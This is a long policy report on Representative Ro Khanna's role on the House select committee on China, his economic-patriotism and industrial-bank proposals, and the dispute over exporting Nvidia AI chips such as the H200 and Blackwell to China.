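# Ro Khanna on US–China AI competition, chips and national security

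## Khanna's role on the House China committee and the chips in dispute

Ro Khanna, a Democrat, has represented California's 17th district in the US House of Representatives since January 2017. The district covers part of Silicon Valley, including Santa Clara, where the chip designer Nvidia has its headquarters. Since January 2026 he has been ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the House select committee on China, which investigates American competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In that role he judges what China should be able to buy, while representing constituents who sell AI chips.

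Khanna belongs to the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the left wing of his party in the House, and his approach to China combines industrial policy with diplomacy. A South China Morning Post profile, which ran in The Star as *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats*, describes him as an early supporter of what became the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put $53 billion into American semiconductors. In September 2025 he went to China with Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and two other members. It was the first House delegation there since 2019, according to *Democrats Have a Chance to Offer a Smarter China Policy* (Blade-Smith, 2026). Khanna listed international AI safety standards among the delegation's subjects, and some months later he proposed a binding AI treaty with Beijing.

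### What the committee can do, and what its senior Democrat can do

The House created the Select Committee in January 2023 by a vote of 365 to 65. Its founding resolution, *H. Res. 11* (2023), limits it to investigating China's economic, technological and security progress and recommending policy. The committee may hold public hearings but cannot act on legislation, so a member who wants to turn its findings into law has to introduce a bill and persuade another committee to take it up.

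The majority holds most of the power on the House Select Committee on the CCP. Under the *Rules of the Select Committee*, the chair, Republican John Moolenaar of Michigan, calls hearings, chooses their subjects, and is the only member with subpoena power. Khanna may give an opening statement, question witnesses second, call at least one witness, and hire and direct the minority's staff, but he cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents.

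Khanna's remaining options depend on publicity or on Moolenaar's cooperation, which he has sometimes had. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Press Releases* (2026) record two rounds of joint letters from Khanna and Moolenaar in March 2026. One urged three cabinet secretaries and the head of the Federal Communications Commission to act against Futurewei, a company the two men described as a front for the Chinese firm Huawei. The other demanded information from three American underwriters about fraudulent Chinese stock offerings. When the majority has no interest in a subject, Khanna can hold a shadow hearing, which the minority runs alone and without the committee's formal powers. The Democrats' *Press Releases* (2026) from September announce one on human rights in China, scheduled for the 15th, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House.

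The committee has little formal power, but its letters have more influence than that suggests. Blade-Smith, a graduate student at Columbia, recounts that the university cancelled his exchange trip to China after the committee demanded it, with no law or regulation involved. Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, and the consultant Michael Wessel view the committee's influence more favorably. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, they credit it with giving the rest of Congress a head start on rules for American investment in China and on the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal contracts with Chinese biotechnology firms.

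Sources disagree on when Khanna took over as the committee's ranking member. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries appointed him on 5 January 2026 (House Democratic Leader, *Leader Jeffries Statement on the House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*, 2026). Khanna's predecessor, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, who was running for the Senate, said the same day that he would leave the post "later this month" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi to Step Down as Ranking Member of House Select Committee*, 2026). The handover therefore came after the announcement, but neither Jeffries nor Krishnamoorthi gave a date for it. An older version of Wikipedia's *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition* gives 23 January, without a source.

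Jeffries appointed Khanna only "for the duration of the Congress", which ends in January 2027. The committee also lapses then unless the House renews it. Democrats won the House in November 2026, so the decision is theirs, and they disagree. Gregory Meeks, who expects to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to absorb the China committee, according to Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026), a Taiwanese report. Doshi and Wessel want to keep it with a new mandate. If it survives under similar rules, a Democrat will hold the subpoena power that Khanna has lacked, though the terms of his appointment don't guarantee that he will be the one to hold it.

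### Where he broke with his party

Khanna had sat on the committee from the start, but he voted against its best-known project, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The bill required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The House passed it as a stand-alone bill on 13 March 2024 by 352 to 65. Democrats split 155 to 50, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of March 13, 2024* (2024). Khanna was one of the 50 and, according to The Star, the only Select Committee Democrat among them.

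The measure returned on 20 April in a larger package, H.R. 8038, which passed 360 to 58. OurCongress' *House vote house-118-2-145* lists Khanna among the 33 Democrats who voted no. This second vote is weaker evidence of his position on TikTok than the first, because the package also included Iran sanctions and fentanyl provisions, according to the bill's title in LegiScan's *Votes*. On the same day he voted for emergency security aid to the Indo-Pacific, which passed 385 to 34 according to the Congressional Record (2024), so a general reluctance to confront Beijing would not explain both votes.

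Khanna objected to the remedy in the TikTok bill. After the March vote, he called the bill "overly broad" and predicted that it would fail under the First Amendment, as Democracy Now! reported in *US House Votes in Favor of TikTok Ban Bill*. On ABC's *This Week*, he said the sponsors had legitimate concerns that Americans' data might reach the Chinese Communist Party and that the party might influence the app's algorithm. He proposed banning the transfer of data abroad and foreign interference in any social media app, whoever owned it. In the interview excerpted in Grabien's *After Voting Against the TikTok Bill*, he argued that such a law would also cover data brokers.

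He took the argument to the Supreme Court in January 2025, in a brief with Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Edward Markey, a Democrat. According to his office's *Rep. Khanna, Sens. Paul, Markey, File Bipartisan, Bicameral Amicus Brief* (2025), they argued that the government's fears were speculative and that less drastic measures could protect users' data. The Court upheld the law a week later without a dissent, relying on the concern about data collection. Khanna was therefore wrong about how the bill would fare in court, but the ruling did not settle whether his narrower law would have been better policy.

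On China issues other than TikTok, Khanna's record is less unusual. Like most Democrats, he opposed Republican proposals to restrict educational cooperation with China, Chinese ownership of property and access to Chinese electric-vehicle parts. But Krishnamoorthi, his predecessor as ranking member, had been a leading sponsor of the TikTok law and a strong advocate of chip controls, and observers on the left and right saw the change as a softening towards China. Blade-Smith, in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, saw a chance to end what he called the committee's "anti-China zealotry". From the right, the Washington Examiner's *New top Democrat on House CCP committee took cash from China-linked donors* (2026) attacked the appointment because Khanna had received donations from businessmen it described as sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party, but acknowledged that he had criticised China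 as an authoritarian surveillance state.

### His first statement as ranking member

On the day of his appointment, Khanna promised "changes in tone" and criticised President Trump for relaxing limits on AI exports, according to The Washington Times (2026). The new tone was evident at his first hearing in the post, on 10 February 2026, which the majority had called to examine how Beijing isolates Taiwan. Khanna acknowledged Chinese coercion in one sentence, then spent most of his time on White House policy, which he called "appeasement".

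In *Ranking Member Ro Khanna Delivers Opening Statement in First Hearing*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Khanna said Trump had made Taiwan's president cancel a visit to the United States to protect trade talks with China. He said that Trump, when asked whether Xi might attack Taiwan, had answered "that's up to him", and that the administration's new National Defense Strategy did not mention the island. But he gave Trump credit for approving an arms sale the previous December.

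Khanna also criticised Beijing. He accused China of dumping goods, extreme subsidies and growing aggression toward Taiwan, and he quoted with approval the committee's first chairman, the Republican Mike Gallagher, on the need to deter an invasion. Khanna called for military deterrence and "principled diplomacy" within existing American commitments. Those are the One-China Policy, under which the United States recognises the government in Beijing without endorsing its claim to Taiwan; the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for defensive arms for Taiwan; and the Six Assurances of 1982, which include an assurance that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to Taiwan.

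He then asked the witnesses, in fairly leading terms, whether Trump had been clear and consistent enough, and they partly agreed. In the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Ro Khanna Questions Witnesses During Select Committee Hearing* (2026), Mira Rapp-Hooper of the Asia Group said a clear statement of policy would help. Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra University, thought the administration had been "a bit better" on this but wanted to hear the policy from the president himself.

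This was a hard line for a supposed dove, and it fits poorly with what his admirers on the left had hoped for. A month later, Blade-Smith warned Democrats against answering Trump by calling him soft on China, and "appeasement" is very nearly that charge. Khanna's position is consistent if, as he claims, deterrence and negotiation support each other. But he is still attacking Trump for conceding too much to Beijing while asking for more talks with it.

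### Why the chips matter

Taiwan also matters to AI because TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer whose American investments Khanna praised in the same statement, makes Nvidia's AI chips.

Training an AI model means repeatedly multiplying very large grids of numbers and slightly adjusting the model's parameters after each round. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, compared with a few on an ordinary processor, and has fast memory beside its arithmetic units to keep them supplied with data. Developers wire thousands of chips together to work on one model. The combined computing power they use to train and run models is called compute. A developer with poorer chips can make up for it by using more of them, but this takes more electricity, money and engineering.

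Few companies can supply advanced AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025, chips from American firms made up 96 percent of the world's AI compute, with Nvidia alone at 67 percent, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The machines that make chips come mostly from the United States, Europe and Japan, which together account for 89 percent of the value added in that industry. Because supply is so concentrated, export controls (government rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods to certain countries) can limit a country's access to chips and the machines that make them.

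The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. It requires a licence to send China any chip above a performance threshold it sets, and decides how strictly to judge the applications. Its authority extends to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology. Performance is measured mainly by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The basic licence threshold is 4,800.

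Three generations of Nvidia chips figure in the dispute. Hopper, the oldest, dates from 2022. Its H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score near 15,800. The H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia weakened to stay under the American limit, scores about 2,400 but keeps fast memory, which makes it more useful for running models than for training them. Blackwell followed in 2024, and its B200 scores about 36,000. Nvidia scheduled Rubin, the newest, for the second half of 2026.

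The rules have changed often since the first broad controls:

- **7 October 2022.** The Biden administration requires licences for chips that exceed limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips, and for advanced chipmaking tools. Nvidia responds with versions for China that have slower links.
- **17 October 2023.** The Bureau drops the link-speed test, which catches those versions as well. Nvidia designs the H20.
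- **2 December 2024.** The controls expand to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to more chipmaking tools.
- **January to May 2025.** The outgoing Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, the "diffusion rule". The Trump administration announces its repeal before companies have to comply.
- **April to August 2025.** The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, then agrees to grant licences, and then arranges to take 15 percent of the revenue.
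- **8 December 2025.** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. He excludes Blackwell and Rubin.

The Bureau turned that announcement into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 does not. Exporters must also have the chips tested in the United States and limit shipments to China to half the volume they sell to American customers.

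Congress, by contrast, has been trying to tighten controls. A 2026 survey by the American Action Forum covers four bipartisan bills. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed, would extend controls to Chinese customers who rent restricted chips through cloud services abroad. The Chip Security Act, which had cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee, would require better tracking to combat smuggling. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on the most advanced chips into law, and the MATCH Act would press allies to align their rules on chipmaking tools. The administration, meanwhile, went beyond hardware and restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. The American Action Forum judges that controls can slow China but will not stop it, given smuggling, gaps between allies and the ability of Chinese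 firms to do more with less.

Chip rules do not directly restrict two of the ways AI capability spreads. One is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes far less compute than building the stronger model did, and ordinary access over the internet can be enough. The other is the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Running such a model for millions of users still takes many chips, so a country short of compute can have the model but be unable to offer it widely.

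## His case for competing through investment at home

Khanna has put more of his effort into expanding what the United States can make than into limiting what China can buy through export controls. He calls this programme economic patriotism, and *Economic Patriotism*, a page on his website, defines it as "a national mission to build up our economy in every community". He applies it to both China and AI, though the definition mentions neither. At a Pennsylvania town hall in May 2025, he proposed joining "the technology, the robotics, the AI from my district" to the state's industrial know-how, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

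He gave the fullest account of how this applies to China in a speech at Stanford on 24 April 2023, transcribed in the Hoover Institution's *Rebalancing China with New Economic Patriotism* (2023). He rejected containment, the attempt to weaken China by denying it markets and technology. He said his plan was "not a call for decoupling or autarky". He wanted China to buy more American pork, soybeans and corn, and argued that relying less on exports would serve China's development.

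He also departed from free trade, calling for "Buy American" rules, a currency accord, duties to offset Chinese subsidies, and a yearly target for cutting the trade deficit with China to almost zero. If Beijing would not rebalance, he was prepared to suspend its permanent normal trade relations, the status that gives Chinese goods the same low tariffs as most other countries' goods. He hoped never to use that threat, but it makes his investment policy partly coercive.

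### The argument and its premises

Khanna's reasoning in 2023 had four steps:

1. Offshoring and the trade deficit weakened the United States.
2. Technological leadership rests on factories, skilled workers and research.
3. A cold war with China would be costly, and statesmanship can prevent one.
4. Public investment at home should therefore carry most of the competition.

**Offshoring.** At Stanford he said the deficit with China had grown from $6 billion in the 1980s to $382 billion in 2022, and that nearly 70,000 American factories had closed since the turn of the century. He blamed the losses for overdoses, political polarisation and resentment of China. The damage is well established, but its size and cause are less certain. In *The Industrial Bank for American Manufacturing Act* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), a one-page case for his latest bill, Khanna and his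 co-sponsors say China's "nonmarket" practices cost 3.7 million Americans their jobs between 2001 and 2018. They cite the Economic Policy Institute, which attributes that number to the growth of the trade deficit as a whole. Subsidies and forced labour explain only part of that growth. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated 2 to 2.4 million lost jobs for 1999 to 2011. Even the lower figure supports Khanna's argument, because it is large and the losses fell heavily on particular towns.

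**Factories and technology.** In a January 2023 interview, *Rep. Khanna on AI, China, and Industrial Policy* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), Khanna said Intel's planned Ohio factories would need PhDs who understand semiconductor production, many of whom were not in the United States. He wanted the government to pay for doctorates in science and engineering and to admit more skilled immigrants. China's record suggests that manufacturing and research grow together. The Federation of American Scientists says China has 35 percent of world manufacturing, three times the American share, and leads research in 66 of 74 technologies.

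AI fits the premise less well, because American companies built their lead in it while the factories were closing. Khanna called that lead "incredible" when he spoke to Albergotti (2023), in *Rep. Ro Khanna on AI worries*. Chip plants do matter a great deal to AI, however. Tarun Chhabra of the AI company Anthropic told senators in December 2025 that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", meaning its ability to make AI chips at scale (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but his point helps to distinguish chips from the other industries on Khanna's list. The case for subsidising steel or paper has to rest on jobs and defence.

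Khanna told Albergotti that the two countries were not in a cold war and that preventing one was "the task of statesmanship". A Taiwan war game the week before the Stanford speech had persuaded him that fighting would be catastrophic. He thought smaller trade imbalances would make war less likely. As an example, he repeated a point from Qin Gang, later China's foreign minister, that Britain's trade deficit with China had helped cause the Opium Wars.

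One old case is weak evidence, and recent experience suggests the opposite. The American goods deficit with China fell by almost a quarter between 2022 and 2024, to about $295 billion, while Washington tightened its chip controls in each of those years. In the same speech, though, Khanna said commerce was not enough to stop an invasion, and he asked for more munitions in the Pacific and faster arms deliveries to Taiwan.

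At Stanford, Khanna was asked for the one thing Washington should do, and he chose rebuilding the industrial base, starting with defence. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Hoover, asked why anyone should trust the job to a government that could not pass a budget on time and had backed Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt. He answered with Alexander Hamilton, Franklin Roosevelt's wartime factories and the Covid vaccine. These examples show that the government can build quickly in an emergency. It is harder to show that it can do so over decades, as control of Congress changes, and the CHIPS and Science Act is the best recent test.

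### What the CHIPS money has built

Khanna wrote one of the law's forerunners, the Endless Frontier Act. He told Albergotti that he first asked for $1 trillion for research over ten years, but Senator Chuck Schumer told him it would never pass.

He usually gives the law's size as $280 billion. Most of that was never guaranteed, because the law set spending ceilings for research agencies and Congress has to vote the money each year. For 2024 Congress gave the National Science Foundation about $9 billion of the $15.6 billion authorised. The law did guarantee $53 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to subsidise factories and $11 billion for research. Chipmakers also get a tax credit on what they invest in a plant, which was originally 25 percent and is 35 percent for property they bring into service after 2025. The Commerce Department negotiates each subsidy with the company and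 pays it in stages as the work advances.

In 2023 Khanna credited the act with two factories, Intel's in Ohio and Micron's in upstate New York. Neither was making chips at the start of 2026. Intel had planned to open its factory in 2025, but in February of that year it delayed the opening to 2030 or 2031. Micron broke ground in January 2026 and expects production to begin around 2030.

The Arizona projects have gone better. TSMC began volume production there in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from the plant. Intel started making its most advanced chips in the state the same year. The act deserves part of the credit, since TSMC enlarged its plans after Congress passed it, but the company had already chosen the site in 2020. The Blackwell wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

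Khanna told an Ohio audience in April 2025 that federal money for companies like Intel had attracted more than ten times as much private investment, according to Mahoning Matters' *California Democrat brings Trump, Vance critique to Ohio*. That roughly matches Intel's plans, since the company won a $7.9 billion award and expected to invest nearly $90 billion by 2030. But the ratio is based on planned spending, including whatever Intel would have spent without a subsidy. Later in 2025, the Trump administration converted most of Intel's unpaid award into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. The subsidies have helped produce working factories, but not yet in Ohio, the sort of place where Khanna most wanted them.

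The delays matter more for AI than for most industries. Nvidia releases a new chip generation about every two years, so a plant that Congress subsidised in 2022 but opens in 2030 arrives four generations later. It may still be valuable then, but it can't affect who leads in the meantime.

### A council to plan and a bank to lend

Khanna argues that industrial policy might fail because of poor coordination, so he proposes a White House council modelled on the National Security Council. He told Welch and Schneider that the president would direct it and that it would get the agencies that handle finance, permits, labour standards and training to work on the same projects. He has called it both a National Development Council and an Economic Development Council. In July 2026 he was still proposing it, as a body that would decide which projects get funding, according to *Bucks County Native Rep.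 Ro Khanna Pitches New Economic Patriotism* (2026).

He first tried to legislate the idea with Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator. Their National Development Strategy and Coordination Act would have set up a committee of cabinet-level agencies and provided $20 billion over ten years to support federal loans, as reported in Transportation Today's *Sen. Rubio, Rep. Khanna introduce legislation to rebuild American industries*. Rubio chose that amount, while Khanna wanted $2 trillion. The Treasury's Federal Financing Bank would have controlled the money. Khanna wanted the bank to act as a "scaling bank" that would pay for factories once private investors had backed a technology.

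His current bill, the *Industrial Bank for American Manufacturing Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), falls between those figures. Khanna introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other Democrats, Debbie Dingell and Tom Suozzi. The bill's "bank" would be a Treasury fund under the Secretary of Commerce and would take no deposits.

The money would come from Section 301 tariffs, which Washington has charged on many Chinese goods since 2018 in response to unfair trade practices. Half of each year's revenue, up to $15 billion, would go into the fund. The sponsors say those tariffs raised $38.26 billion in fiscal 2024, enough to reach the cap. The Secretary could then make loans of up to 25 years, buy shares or give grants, with no single award above $500 million. The authority to commit money would end after ten years.

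Recipients would have to pay prevailing wages on construction, use apprentices and spend at least 1 percent of the award on training. They could not use the money to expand in China, and only firms with fewer than 500 employees could use it for dividends or share buybacks. The Secretary would give priority to several kinds of applicant, including those in areas that lost at least a quarter of their manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2023.

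Khanna called the proposed bank one of the boldest industrial proposals since Roosevelt's (How to Buy American, *Democratic lawmakers propose bank funded by China tariffs to boost US manufacturing*). It would provide at most $150 billion over ten years, less than a tenth of what he wanted in 2023. The $500 million limit suits a parts maker or a small materials plant, but it is small next to the $7.9 billion that Intel won and would do little to get an advanced chip factory built.

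Funding the investment with tariffs also works against its purpose. American importers pay the tariffs and pass on much of the cost, and the revenue shrinks if the policy succeeds in replacing Chinese goods. The money now goes to the Treasury's general fund, so if it were redirected, Congress would have to borrow, raise taxes or cut spending elsewhere to replace it.

Khanna's case against relying on tariffs alone is stronger. In May 2026, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP said manufacturers had shed about 100,000 jobs since Trump's return and factory construction had fallen 12 percent (*Ranking Member Ro Khanna Announces Select Committee 'Heartland Tour'*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance pointed to recent growth in manufacturing employment the same month, according to New Kerala's *Vance links US factory revival to China challenge* (2026). Both claims can be true if hiring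 picked up after a longer decline.

PolicyRisk lists the bill as H.R. 9912, with no roll-call votes and no Republican co-sponsor. If it isn't enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Khanna would have to introduce it again.

### The memory-chip letter

In July 2026 Khanna applied his argument for investment at home to a shortage of the ordinary memory used in phones and laptops. Manufacturers make less of this memory when they shift production to the fast memory in AI chips, and prices rise. Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the shortage, citing reports that the department might be delaying or reconsidering CHIPS awards to two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix.

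He linked the awards to consumer prices and to China. He argued that uncertainty over the money could discourage investment while AI is driving up demand, and that electronics makers may turn to Chinese suppliers if American and allied companies can't supply enough memory. He asked Lutnick to say by 15 August whether the department was changing the awards and how it would deal with the shortage (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna Seeks Answers from Commerce on Rising Consumer Electronics Prices*, 2026).

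This is persuasive as an account of long-run dependence, and it shows why Khanna counts allied companies as part of American capacity. The two awards are weaker evidence. The Commerce Department made them in December 2024 for Samsung plants in Texas that make processors and an SK Hynix plant in Indiana that packages memory, so neither would have added much to the supply of memory chips. Even a new memory factory takes years to build, so paying the awards promptly would not have made laptops cheaper in 2026.

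### Whether investment can replace export controls

*Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that domestic investment is not enough. It criticises what it calls the dominant view in Washington, that nearly all the effort should go into speeding America up, and says the United States must also slow China down. Chhabra's testimony supports this for AI. If China is investing heavily in energy, talent and chips but is behind on chips, controls act on its main weakness now, while an American factory that opens in 2030 does not.

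Khanna treats investment as a complement to export controls, one that helps AI most in the years after the new plants open. In January 2023 he told Welch and Schneider that the controls were important, and he praised the Biden administration for getting the Netherlands and Japan to join them. He wanted them confined to the most sensitive technology, and has since had to decide chip by chip what that includes. He also saw that controls could conflict with his goal of closing the trade deficit. Semiconductors are a major American export, he told Albergotti, so ending all sales to China would widen the deficit.

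### What he changed by 2026, and the objection from the left

Khanna set out his China strategy again in New York on 21 September 2026, three days before Xi Jinping was due at the White House. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) summarised his themes as safeguards against losing control of AI, American economic competitiveness, effective deterrence and diplomacy. The last three were already in the Stanford speech. That speech mentioned AI safeguards in only one sentence, in a list of possible agreements with Beijing, but they now came first.

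His economic programme had changed more. In *Beyond The Epstein Class*, delivered at the National Press Club in April 2026, Khanna (2026) kept the CHIPS Act as his model and proposed a National Industrial Bank. But he now blamed automation and concentrated wealth alongside offshoring, and he added 1,000 trade schools, profit-sharing for workers and a tax on billionaires. He left out the yearly deficit target and the currency accord, and did not mention China.

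Less than four weeks earlier, in *The Nation*, Blade-Smith had urged Democrats to make that separation. He argued that tying investment in jobs and education to one foreign rival turns every domestic debate into a geopolitical fight and weakens support for the investment. He also blamed the committee for spreading hostility and said its pressure had led Purdue University to stop admitting graduate students from China.

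Khanna does not appear to have answered him directly, but in a 2023 speech at Stanford he had explained the hostility differently. He said Americans resent China because they saw their parents' jobs go there, so bringing work home would reduce "the anger and vitriol". In the same speech he called proposals to expel Chinese nationals from American classrooms and companies "a profound mistake". In the committee in June 2026, he called a witness, Michael Lucci of the advocacy group State Armor, racist for his comments on denaturalisation. He later defended the charge to Seth, who reported it in *US lawmaker defends calling witness 'racist' in explosive China committee clash* (2026).

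That answers the charge of prejudice better than the charge about framing. When Khanna introduced the industrial bank in July, he again began with China, saying it had pursued a strategy "designed to hollow out American manufacturing", according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna, Dingell, Suozzi Introduce Industrial Bank for American Manufacturing Act* (2026). The bill would spend revenue from tariffs on Chinese goods, so it would have been hard to introduce it without mentioning China.

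The two men also disagree about Chinese investment. Blade-Smith would welcome it through joint ventures, so that American companies could learn from stronger Chinese competitors. Khanna's bill would deny money to any manufacturer in partnership with a "prohibited foreign entity". That category in tax law includes companies organised in China, so the joint ventures Blade-Smith recommends would be ineligible.

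## DeepSeek, export controls and which chips to sell China

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, and DeepSeek said it had spent far less than the companies that made them. Washington had been restricting China's access to chips for more than two years, so R1's performance suggested that the controls had either failed or been too loose.

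Congress was unsure at first, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, wondered whether China was lying or had found a method that needed fewer chips. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed the Biden administration's AI policies for holding America back. Mark Warner, a Democrat, wanted to know how to keep the most advanced models out of Chinese hands.

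The Select Committee's leaders quickly decided that the controls needed tightening. On 30 January Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, then the ranking member, wrote to the national security adviser, Mike Waltz. In their letter, which appears in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), they pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the American "embargo on high-end chips" a major obstacle. DeepSeek had also relied heavily on the H800, which Nvidia designed to fall just outside the first controls.

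They asked Waltz to consider restricting the H20 as well, barring federal agencies from buying Chinese AI, and requiring strict licences for countries such as Singapore. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, though most of the goods went to users elsewhere. Nvidia replied that its products "comply with all requirements set by the government", according to a Reuters story on WDEZ. The two men were complaining that the H800 had also complied with the rules when Nvidia designed it.

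DeepSeek had benefited from a gap in the controls that the Commerce Department closed in October 2023, so R1 is poor evidence that controls cannot work. It better supports the claim that good engineering can make up for weaker chips, something no revision of the rules would prevent.

In April 2025 the two leaders published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called the company a serious threat to national security. According to the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the report found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, shaped its answers to suit the Communist Party, and had probably trained its model on material taken unlawfully from American models. It was more cautious about chips, saying that DeepSeek had reportedly used more than 60,000 from Nvidia, which "may have been obtained" by evading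 the controls. Its recommendations included rewarding insiders who report violations, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

Khanna sat on the committee throughout, but its two leaders produced the letter and the report. No 2025 statement by him about DeepSeek has been found, so it is unclear which lesson he drew from R1.

### Two ways to decide when a chip is old enough

After his first hearing as ranking member in February 2026, Khanna told reporters, "We certainly shouldn't be sending them Rubins. We shouldn't be sending them Blackwells." But Nellis reported for Reuters, in *Top Democrat on US House China committee open to Nvidia H200 sales*, that Khanna would accept sales of older chips once America had "a two-year, three-year advantage".

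Khanna did not endorse Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200, but he drew the line between chip generations exactly where Trump had. A month earlier, he had criticised Trump for relaxing limits on AI exports. The two statements are compatible if he objected to other parts of Trump's policy, but together they left his view of the H200 unclear.

Krishnamoorthi's view was clearer, since he had co-sponsored a bill in 2025 to block the H200 sales. Moolenaar also opposed those sales, but he did not want to ban all chip sales to China. In the summer of 2025 he had proposed a "rolling technical threshold" to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. Under this proposal, Nvidia could sell chips slightly better than the best that China makes at scale, and the limit would rise as Chinese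 chips improved. He also wanted to hold China's total AI compute to 10 percent of America's. He aimed to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology without letting them catch up.

Khanna's rule compares a chip with the best American chips, while Moolenaar's compares it with the best Chinese ones, so they can lead to opposite decisions about the same chip. The H200 came out in 2024, the same year as the first Blackwell chips, which are better. Under Khanna's rule, the H200 passes a two-year test in 2026 and a three-year test in 2027.

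The H200 fails Moolenaar's test. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Feith (2026) in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. The H200 has the H100's processing power and more memory. Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, called it "far beyond anything China can produce at scale". China will not match its processing power until 2028, according to a letter from Rep. Amo's office about the sales. If that is right, the H200 would pass the test in about 2028, or slightly sooner because Moolenaar allows a small margin.

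It is harder to say when Khanna's rule would allow Blackwell sales to China, because he did not specify when the waiting period starts. If it starts when a chip is released, Blackwell reached two years in 2026 and will reach three in 2027. If it starts when America has a better chip, it would run from the release of Rubin, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026, and Blackwell would qualify in late 2028 or 2029. The later dates fit his words better, since Americans have no advantage over a Chinese buyer of Blackwells until they have a better chip.

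Khanna's rule is simple to apply and doesn't require anyone to estimate what Chinese factories can do. But it doesn't account for how far ahead an old American chip still is. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If the gap keeps widening, a three-year-old Nvidia chip could be a bigger leap for China in 2029 than the H200 was in 2026, and Khanna's rule would still allow its sale.

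Moolenaar's rule deals with that problem, but someone has to decide which chips count as made in China. In December 2025 he told Lutnick that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to come from Taiwan and South Korea, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025). If that chip does not count as Chinese, the rule's threshold falls.

His 10 percent cap is also looser than it sounds. Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that count chips in equivalents of the B300, a Blackwell model. They put American production in 2026 at about 6.89 million and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 percent of the American total. Applied to 2026 production alone, the cap would be 689,000, leaving room for China to import at least 529,000 B300-equivalents, more than three times Huawei's highest estimated output. Chips China has already smuggled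 in would use up some of that room. For now, though, Moolenaar's limit on the quality of each chip would restrict China more than his limit on the total.

Khanna said he was fine with American chips going into "refrigerators and dishwashers", but that example doesn't fit the H200, which draws up to 700 watts, costs tens of thousands of dollars and is made for data centres. Household appliances use cheap controllers that fall far below the threshold for an export licence. He may only have meant that old technology ends up in ordinary products. But Chinese companies want the H200 for training and running AI models, and anyone who defends selling it has to accept that use.

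### Distillation and the case for a testing centre

In April 2026 the Select Committee held a hearing on what it called China's campaign to steal America's AI edge. *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) began with smuggling and a $2.5 billion case that the Justice Department had announced the month before. Khanna focused more on distillation, asking whether it was the most significant way China would illicitly acquire advanced models.

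None of the three witnesses gave him a plain yes, according to the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called it "certainly a major issue" but said access to compute was "up there". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute was more worried about theft of the models themselves, and said American companies could not prevent it if Beijing decided to try.

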